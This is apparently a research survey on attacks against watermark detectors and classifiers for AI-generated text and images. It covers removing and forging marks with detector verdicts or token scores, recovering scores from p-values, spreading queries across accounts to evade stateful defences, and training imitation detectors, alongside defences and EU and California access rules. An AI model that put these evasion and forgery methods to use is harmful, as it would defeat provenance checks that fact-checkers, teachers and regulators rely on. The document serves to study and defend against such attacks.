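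The table compares it with the green-red watermark, using one key for each.

| Watermark | Attack | Blind | With verdicts | With token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Gumbel-max | Removal by word edits | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Gumbel-max | Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Gumbel-max | Forgery by word edits | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
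| Green-red | Removal by rephrasing | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Green-red | Removal by word edits | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Green-red | Forgery by rephrasing | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Green-red | Forgery by word edits | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Token scores help with small edits to Gumbel-max text because the evidence is so uneven. Even in unmarked text, the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens contributes about a third of the total. An attacker who can see the scores replaces those tokens first, while a blind attacker finds them only by luck. In the green-red watermark every green token counts the same, which is probably why the scores helped less there. (With two green-red keys, though, they raised removal by word edits from 34.4% to 98.7%.)

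### What verdicts add

The attackers with verdict access still chose their changes blindly and used the verdicts only to decide when to stop. This barely helped with word edits, because they could replace only a tenth of the words and couldn't learn from a verdict which words mattered.

Verdicts helped more with rephrasing, because the attacker could submit looser and looser rewrites and keep the first that passed. The attacker also changed the text less as a result. The average change was 0.046 with verdicts and 0.054 without, on an automatic measure where untouched text scores 0.

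Retrying helped less than it would have if the attempts were independent. Against a two-key version of Gumbel-max, single blind rewrites of three increasing strengths succeeded 59%, 71% and 82% of the time. If the outcomes were independent, at least one of the three would succeed 98% of the time. The attacker who saw the detector's verdicts could try several strengths up to the same maximum, but succeeded 92.9% of the time. Rewriting apparently failed repeatedly on some texts, as in the earlier example where most of the retries were on the hardest essays.

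Changing the paraphraser mattered more than seeing the detector's verdicts. Switching to a different small open model raised blind removal of the two-key watermark from 82.0% to 99.1%, although the rewrites also departed further from the original (0.079 instead of 0.052).

An attacker can use verdicts to choose which edits to make. The sensitivity attack, for example, uses verdicts near the cut-off to find which changes matter. Milis and colleagues write that an attacker can't use verdicts to choose which words to edit, but this is true only of the attackers they tested. None of those attackers tried such a search, so the experiment's figures are a lower bound on the value of verdict access.

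### Why a p-value reveals token scores

A p-value depends only on the text's total score and its length, so an attacker who knows the distribution of scores for unmarked text can convert a p-value back into a total score. The attacker can then estimate a token's score by subtracting the total without the token from the total with it.

If a text of 360 tokens has a p-value of 0.001, its total score must be about 421.5. If adding a token lowers the p-value to 0.0007, the new total is about 424.8, so that token scored about 3.3, over three times the average for a token in unmarked text.

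The method is exact when the attacker adds tokens at the end, as in rephrasing. Changing a token in the middle makes the estimate noisy, because the watermark computes each token's random numbers from the three tokens before it, so the change also alters the random numbers for the next three tokens. The attacker also needs at least twice as many queries as with published token scores. Milis and colleagues derive this equivalence mathematically but give no success rates for attackers who see only p-values.

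### Forgery depends on access

Attackers without access to the detector succeeded in forging a watermark on human text at about the detector's false positive rate. Seeing the detector's verdicts barely changed their success rate. Seeing its token scores made forgery practical, though the best method depended on the watermark.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave attackers the detection scores of three watermarks. The attackers succeeded in 96–100% of removal attempts and 85–98% of forgery attempts. Forgery took about three queries per token, or roughly 600 for a text of 200 tokens. The attackers could let a model write new text to suit the detector, which is easier than marking a given human answer. The experiment had no comparison group of attackers without detector access, so it doesn't show how much of the success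 came from querying the detector.

They also tried adding noise to the scores, computed from a secret key so that an attacker could not average it away by resubmitting the same text. For the green-red watermark, successful forgeries fell to zero, while the detector's accuracy dropped only from 98.2% to 97.2%. The noise was less effective against removal, because rewriting the text removes many watermarks even when the attacker learns nothing from the scores.

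Attackers can sometimes forge a watermark without access to the detector, by collecting many marked texts and inferring which tokens the watermark favors. Milis and colleagues found that this worked for most texts when the watermark's random numbers depended on the two preceding tokens, but for at most 3% when they depended on three.

### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues conclude that companies running models should not publish token scores for their whole watermark. They instead propose giving the model two keys and having it pick one at random for each token. The company releases a detector for the first key and keeps the second secret. Anyone can check a text against the public key, while the company combines the scores under both keys in a more sensitive test.

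An untouched text should score about equally under the two keys. Changes made without querying the detector weaken both signals alike, but an attacker guided by the public detector mostly changes the public signal. The provider therefore subtracts the private score from the public score at every token and adds up the differences. A very negative sum suggests removal, and a very positive sum suggests forgery.

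To judge whether a sum could have arisen by chance, the provider reverses the sign of each difference at random, adds the differences up again, and repeats this 50,000 times. The method is valid because either key was equally likely at each token. If only ten tokens differed, all by the same amount and in favour of the private key, only one of the 1,024 possible sign patterns would favour it as strongly, which is just enough to count as tampering at the one-in-1,000 level.

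The provider checks for removal when the combined score shows no mark, and for forgery when it shows one. Unmarked text can fail either test, so its false positive rate doubles to about two in 1,000.

The table gives the results for word edits. An attack fools the provider only if it gets past both tests.

| Share of words replaced | Blind removal fools provider | Removal with scores fools public detector | Removal with scores fools provider | Forgery with scores fools public detector | Forgery with scores fools provider |
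|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 91.5% | 18.2% | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 99.8% | 32.4% | 56.3% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 26.9% | 99.9% | 2.9% | 99.3% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.6% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Token scores helped the attacker only at the smaller budgets. At a 20% budget, edits guided by the scores unbalanced the two signals so badly that blind edits worked nine times as often. Blind rephrasing also worked better than guided rephrasing, fooling the provider 81.7% of the time compared with 63.4%.

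This protection leaves the public with a weaker detector. With half the signal, it missed 9.0% of unaltered marked texts, while the combined test missed 1.7%. Milis and colleagues also repeated the 20% test in 17 languages, with at most 72 texts in each. Guided removal fooled the provider 1.4% of the time in English but 63.9% in Hindi, where the watermark was weakest to begin with.

Blind rephrasing leaves the two signals balanced, so the tampering test can't detect it. Milis and colleagues tried to fix this by making the public signal more fragile, so that any rewriting would damage it first. With this change, the combined test lost more detections than the tampering test gained.

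### Attackers who know about the second test

An attacker who knows about the tampering test can aim for a point moderately past the public cut-off, far enough to mislead the combined test but not far enough to unbalance the signals. To do this, the attacker must see at least the public p-value. With the best of three such targets, guided rephrasing removed the mark 98.7% of the time. Blind rephrasing that changed the text by a similar amount removed it 93.3% of the time, so the detector's answers added about five percentage points.

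Query access helped much more with forgery. With the best of the three targets, 44.7% of forgeries made by editing words fooled the provider, compared with 18.8% when attackers ignored the second test. Milis and colleagues call the provider's liability "real but bounded". But catching little more than half of the forgeries is weak protection for a company that someone wants to blame for a libel.

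A split watermark whose public detector returns only verdicts resisted attack better. Attackers who could replace up to 40% of the words and stopped as soon as the verdict changed fooled the public detector 99.1% of the time, but the provider only 10.3%, because most of the private signal was still there when they stopped. Attackers who ignored the verdict and used their whole allowance fooled the provider 75.3% of the time, though they changed the text much more. For the same amount of change, attackers who continued somewhat past the public cut-off did slightly better than those who edited without using the verdict.

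### Longer texts

These results are for texts of about a page. Blind rephrasing works much less well on larger amounts of text, because it leaves a faint trace of the watermark that adds up. When the provider scored about 300 tokens of moderately rephrased text, the attack succeeded 75.2% of the time. It succeeded 10.3% of the time with 1,500 tokens and 0.2% with 3,000. Heavier rephrasing still succeeded 14.8% of the time at 3,000 tokens, but almost never at 7,400.

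Access to the detector could therefore matter more for a long report than for a short answer. Guided rephrasing pushed the public score below that of typical unmarked text, so the public trace wouldn't build up in the same way. A long text with an unusually low score would also look suspicious if the provider checked for it. Milis and colleagues did not test their informed attackers at these lengths.

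### Trained classifiers

Blind paraphrasing was once a serious problem for classifiers. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) reported in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* that it cut the detection rate of OpenAI's classifier on GPT-3.5 text from 30.0% to 15.6%. Watermarks were the most resilient detectors they tested. More recently, *Attacking Only Half the Data* reported that one pass through the same paraphraser raised the AUROC of five of nine detectors, although all nine caught fewer AI texts at a 1% false positive rate.

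Feedback from detector scores has a much larger effect. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) tested four open detectors at a 1% false positive rate. On average, they caught 45.0% of untouched AI texts, 28.4% after blind paraphrasing, and 2.4% after rewriting by a model tuned on the scores of two of the detectors. An AI judge rated the tuned model's rewrites 2.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.8 for the blind paraphrases.

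Poorer writing doesn't explain the whole effect. In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tuning raised the share of rewrites that escaped the target detector from 27.6% to 95.7%, even though the rewrites stayed about as similar to the originals as blind paraphrases were.

An attacker who has never queried a particular detector may still get useful feedback from a different one. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) measured the average fall in detection rates across eight detectors, including two for watermarks. Paraphrasing without feedback lowered the rates by 30%, while paraphrasing guided by the scores of a single open classifier lowered them by 81–88%, depending on the classifier.

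None of these three studies limited the attacker to verdicts, and none tested a current commercial classifier. The evidence on Pangram comes from *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, in which its detection rate fell from 77% to 24% against an attacker with no access to it. It is unknown how much further that rate would fall if the attacker could query Pangram.

### Which theories the figures support

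For page-length text, the results fit the practical conclusion of *Watermarks in the Sand* that attackers can often remove a watermark without querying its detector. The results don't test the paper's theorem, because the attacks paraphrased the text once instead of taking a long random walk, and nobody checked whether the rewrites were as good as the originals. That check could matter a great deal, because human review more than halved the average success rate of Harel-Canada and colleagues' blind attacks.

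The measurements strongly support the claim that attackers can search any accessible detector until it fails, but only for detectors that return scores. The claim remains open for detectors that return only verdicts, because the attackers who had only verdicts never searched near the cut-off. The split-key results also give some support to the cryptographers' view. Guided forgery greatly raised the public score but did not change the private score, so querying one half of the watermark did not help attackers imitate the other. Milis and colleagues did not test pseudorandom codes, whose proofs cover queries to a detector that uses the whole key.

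A better test would compare attackers who can't query the detector with those who see only its verdicts and those who see its scores. All three would use the same paraphraser and have the same limit on lost quality, as judged by people. The attackers who see verdicts would use the best known search method. The test would report success rates by number of queries, for texts from 300 to several thousand tokens. If verdicts still added only a few percentage points after thousands of queries, keeping the detector private would do little to prevent watermark removal. Commercial classifiers need the same test separately, because their outputs may help an attacker more than a watermark detector's.

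## Whether access to detectors can be restricted

Several attacks described earlier need thousands or millions of queries. An operator that runs a detector on its own servers can count those queries, charge for them, give less informative answers, or refuse to answer. A detector that would fail against unlimited queries might therefore remain effective for years. Milis and colleagues note that most providers keep their watermark detectors private because an exposed one could help attackers. But European and Californian rules now push AI companies to open their detectors, and query limits don't restrict an attacker who has a copy of the detector.

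### Limits and accounts

The simplest restriction is a daily limit on queries. The table shows how long four attacks from earlier sections would take if each account were limited to 100 a day.

| Attack | Queries | One account | 100 accounts | 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resubmitting rewrites when one in 20 passes | About 20 | Same day | Same day | Same day |
| Forging a watermark on 200 tokens with the help of scores | About 600 | 6 days | Same day | Same day |
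| Sensitivity attack on a 512-by-512 image | At least 262,000 | 7 years | 4 weeks | Same day |
| Recovering the secret rotation of an image watermark | 268 million | 7,350 years | 73 years | 9 months |

The limit makes the last attack infeasible for one person with one account, but it doesn't stop the first. To stop someone from trying 20 rewrites, the operator would need a limit so low that a teacher couldn't check one class's essays in a day.

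Against the larger attacks, the protection depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. Batched queries are especially easy to spread, because the attacker has the whole list at the start. Each account takes a share, and none has to wait for another. If the operator closes a few accounts, the attacker loses only their share of the answers. (Lee and Chang's newer image watermark has a proof against batched queries, however many accounts they come from.)

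An attacker making adaptive queries needs earlier answers to choose later queries, so an operator can slow the attack by delaying each reply. Suppose an attack needs 10,000 queries, each depending on the one before, and the detector takes a minute to answer. The attack would take about a week however many accounts the attacker has. If the queries were independent, the attacker could spread them over 1,000 accounts and finish in ten minutes. But many adaptive attacks need only a few rounds of answers. In the sensitivity attack, the attacker can measure every pixel at the same time, so with enough accounts a one-minute delay would add less than half an hour.

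Operators can require a phone number, a payment card or proof of employment to open an account. This makes extra accounts harder to get and gives the operator someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't reveal what the person intends. A student who fears a false accusation and a student who used AI both have a reason to test an essay before handing it in.

Giving less detailed answers slows attackers down without denying anyone access to the detector. In Milis and colleagues' tests, verdicts helped attackers far less than token scores did. But a fact-checker who sees only "yes" can't tell a borderline case from a near-certain one. A third answer, such as "uncertain", would help the fact-checker, but an attacker could also use it to learn when a text was close to passing.

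### Watching for runs of similar queries

An attacker searching for content that evades a detector usually submits many slightly different versions of the same content. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed catching attackers by this pattern. The defence is "stateful" because the operator remembers earlier queries instead of judging each one separately.

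One system converts every submitted image into 256 numbers, using a neural network trained to give similar-looking images similar numbers. It compares each new image with the 50 most similar ones from the same account. If the average distance is below a threshold, the operator treats the account as an attacker's and closes it, perhaps after a random delay so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the closure.

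One test of this used a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. One standard attack needed an average of 14,720 queries to produce a misclassified image and set off 288 alarms. Another needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks eventually succeeded, but the attacker would have needed a new account after each alarm. At a dollar per account, the first attack would cost about $288 per image.

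Both results amount to one alarm per 51 queries, which is about as early as a system that compares each query with 50 others can react. In effect, the defence allows each account about 50 similar queries and any number of dissimilar ones. An attacker who knew this could use about 295 accounts for 50 queries each and never set off an alarm. The attacker needs nearly the same number of accounts whether or not they avoid alarms, unless the operator also compares queries from different accounts.

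Attackers can also disguise their queries by altering each image in a way that probably won't change the answer. Chen and colleagues tried several such disguises and still recorded an average of at least 100 alarms per attack. But *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that four defences of this type, including the original, were highly vulnerable to attackers who adapted to them, and that changing the defences didn't solve the problem. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that the same attack beats a newer defence only by adding so much noise that the image loses its value. The paper argues, but doesn't prove, that any other adaptive attack would need similar amounts of noise.

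A looser definition of "similar" catches more attackers but also flags more innocent users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these defences can catch at a given false positive rate. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of queries in a random stream of images. If those flags were independent, a fact-checker who submitted 1,000 unrelated images would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

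Honest users of an AI detector would probably set off more alarms than that, because their queries aren't random. A student may check an essay after every revision, and a teacher may submit 30 answers to the same question. Comparing queries across accounts makes the problem worse. When a suspicious picture goes viral, thousands of people may check cropped or compressed copies of it within hours, and their queries would look much like an attack spread over thousands of accounts.

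### Europe's duty to open detectors

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic says there are about 190 signatories. According to the European Commission, the legal duties began on 2 August 2026, and a transition period for older systems ended on 2 December.

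Signatories must offer a free detector for every kind of mark they use. The detector must be open to the general public if they may see the content. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, if the detector is expensive to run. But no signatory may limit how many requests regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, trusted flaggers, researchers, educational institutions or civil society organisations make.

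The main exception is for watermarks in free-form text, meaning plain text outside a file such as a PDF. Signatories may restrict these detectors to verified experts, drawn from much the same groups, until better methods become the state of the art. The Code allows this because text watermarks are less reliable and might mislead the public. This reason is unrelated to security, so the exception would end if text watermarks became reliable, even if queries remained just as useful to attackers.

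Other clauses of the Code address attackers by encouraging rate limits and requiring good cybersecurity practice where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks. An operator can apply a daily limit to the public but not to verified researchers, which gives attackers a reason to steal a researcher's account.

The Code also lets signatories give detailed answers, including what share of the content their AI generated and where the changes are. Such detail could come close to the token scores that made forgery practical in Milis and colleagues' tests. The Code encourages companies to reserve detailed results for some users, but mainly to avoid confusing the others.

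### What an operator may remember

Under the Code, signatories must delete submitted content as soon as the check is complete. They may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to maintain security and prevent abuse, but never a verbatim copy. A log of who sent a request and when is enough to enforce a daily limit, but not to run Chen and colleagues' defence, which compares the content of different queries.

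Their system keeps 256 numbers per image instead of the image itself, partly to protect privacy. It is unclear whether the Code would count those numbers as minimal data, because they describe what the image looks like, which is what makes them useful. An ordinary cryptographic hash, which turns a file into a short and apparently random code, reveals much less. But it changes completely when one letter changes, so it can catch only exact repeats.

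As a compromise, the operator could hash every run of ten consecutive words. A text of 200 words has 191 such runs, and replacing one word changes at most ten of them, so the operator could see that two submissions were about 95% the same without storing either text. But a thorough paraphrase might change every run, and the defence would then miss it. The hashes also aren't fully private, because anyone who obtained them could test whether a particular document had passed through the detector. That would worry a journalist checking a leaked memo.

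The Code allows companies to store fingerprints of their own models' output as an optional measure. A company might then count how many queries resemble each fingerprint without keeping the queries themselves. But the Code also lets users control what the company logs, so an attacker could presumably opt out of logging before generating the text.

### California's version

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, also requires AI companies to provide detection tools, but only for images, video and audio. A second law, AB 853, moved the starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains. California changed this requirement again in SB 1000, which took effect immediately on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes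 the changes.

The act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, with a few exemptions. The company behind the system must either offer a free public "disclosure verification tool" that other software can query automatically or direct users to a suitable tool from someone else.

Companies may restrict access to their detectors within limits. The earlier wording, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2*, allowed reasonable limits only against demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of the AI system. The new text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, also allows limits to prevent malicious misuse of the detection tool. That seems to cover someone who submits altered copies of a marked image until the detector fails to flag one.

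However, a company can't make access depend on personal information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker must supply something for each new account, such as a phone number, a credit card or a fee. The tool has to be free, which rules out the fee, and a company might struggle to show that it needs a phone number to check a picture.

California's rules on keeping submitted content have become looser than the European ones. SB 942 barred companies from keeping this content longer than necessary to comply with the law. SB 1000 replaced this rule with limits on personal information, so an operator may have more freedom to store fingerprints of images, at least when the images show no identifiable people.

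TechInformed reports that AB 853 also added duties that start on 1 January 2027 for large online platforms and sites that host AI models, and on 1 January 2028 for makers of cameras and other recording devices. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the measures signed on 30 September. The ban may discourage a business with a reputation to protect, but probably not an anonymous spammer.

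### Who can query detectors now

In late 2026, companies mostly restrict access to text detectors and make other detectors publicly available. Anthropic offers its text watermark detector in private preview to organisations on the Code's list, such as regulators, media and researchers, and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Others can register interest, and the company plans to widen access over time. Anyone can use its free checker for Content Credentials, the signed metadata that Claude attaches to files.

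Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* explains that anyone can upload an image, video or audio file in Gemini, Search or Chrome and ask whether Google's AI made it. A separate portal, which Google first tested with journalists, also recognises content from partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA. For businesses, Google is previewing an automated image-checking service with selected partners such as Canva and Shutterstock. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* reports that the service doesn't retain the images, so it can't compare new queries with stored copies of old ones.

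Google has no public tool for detecting watermarks in text from the Gemini API, so customers can't check the text themselves. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a company representative first told customers that the text had no watermark, then corrected this and confirmed that it did. Google has released an open-source text detector, but it works only for people who run their own model with their own keys.

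Access is therefore most restricted for text detectors, where restriction may help least. Milis and colleagues found that rephrasing without querying the detector often removes simple watermarks from page-length texts, so keeping a text detector private mainly protects against forgery and very light editing. Queries are potentially more useful against image detectors, because an attacker can search near the cut-off in tiny steps, yet these are the detectors that companies have opened to everyone.

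### Leaks and imitations

Every restriction so far depends on attackers having to query the detector through its operator. Someone with a copy of the detector can run it themselves, with no limit, delay or log. The Code lets companies provide a detector as downloadable software or a public specification. This is harmless for signed metadata, which people verify with a public key, but it would remove access control for a watermark with a secret key.

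A leaked key usually makes forgery easy as well. Anyone with the key to a green-red watermark, for example, can write text with enough green tokens to pass as watermarked. *DHMark* (2026) points out more generally that if outsiders can use a detection rule to construct marked text, finding the mark no longer proves where the text came from. The split-key scheme limits this damage by keeping a second key private.

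The operator can change a leaked key, but that protects only new content. The Code requires a replacement detector to recognise content that the company marked earlier, so the detector has to keep checking for the leaked key, and a forger can keep using that key.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold the key. If 200 organisations had copies and each had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 87%. Giving the organisations online accounts instead is much safer, since the operator can close a stolen account.

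The Code may make those accounts harder to supervise. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a standard way of passing queries between companies. If a query arrives through another company's service, the operator may not know who sent it and can't easily limit each person's queries.

Attackers may not need the original detector if they can practise on a similar one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that query records cannot reveal an attack prepared entirely offline. Cheng and colleagues found that feedback from one open classifier can help an attacker evade other detectors too. For watermarks, *SynthID-Image* (2025) warns that openly releasing one model from a family could make the private models in that family easier to attack.

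An attacker could also train an imitation of the detector on the operator's answers. The queries could be ordinary, unrelated texts sent from many accounts, so a defence that looks for similar queries would have little to detect. Once the imitation was good enough, the attacker could query it without limit to find a text that passes, and submit only that text to the real detector.

Secret keys offer some protection against attackers who practise on a substitute detector. Classifiers often pick up the same habits of AI writing, so an attacker who learns to fool one has a good chance of fooling another. But practising on a text watermark reveals nothing about which words a watermark with an unrelated key favours. Building the watermark from a pseudorandom code also makes it infeasible to train an imitation detector on marked texts.
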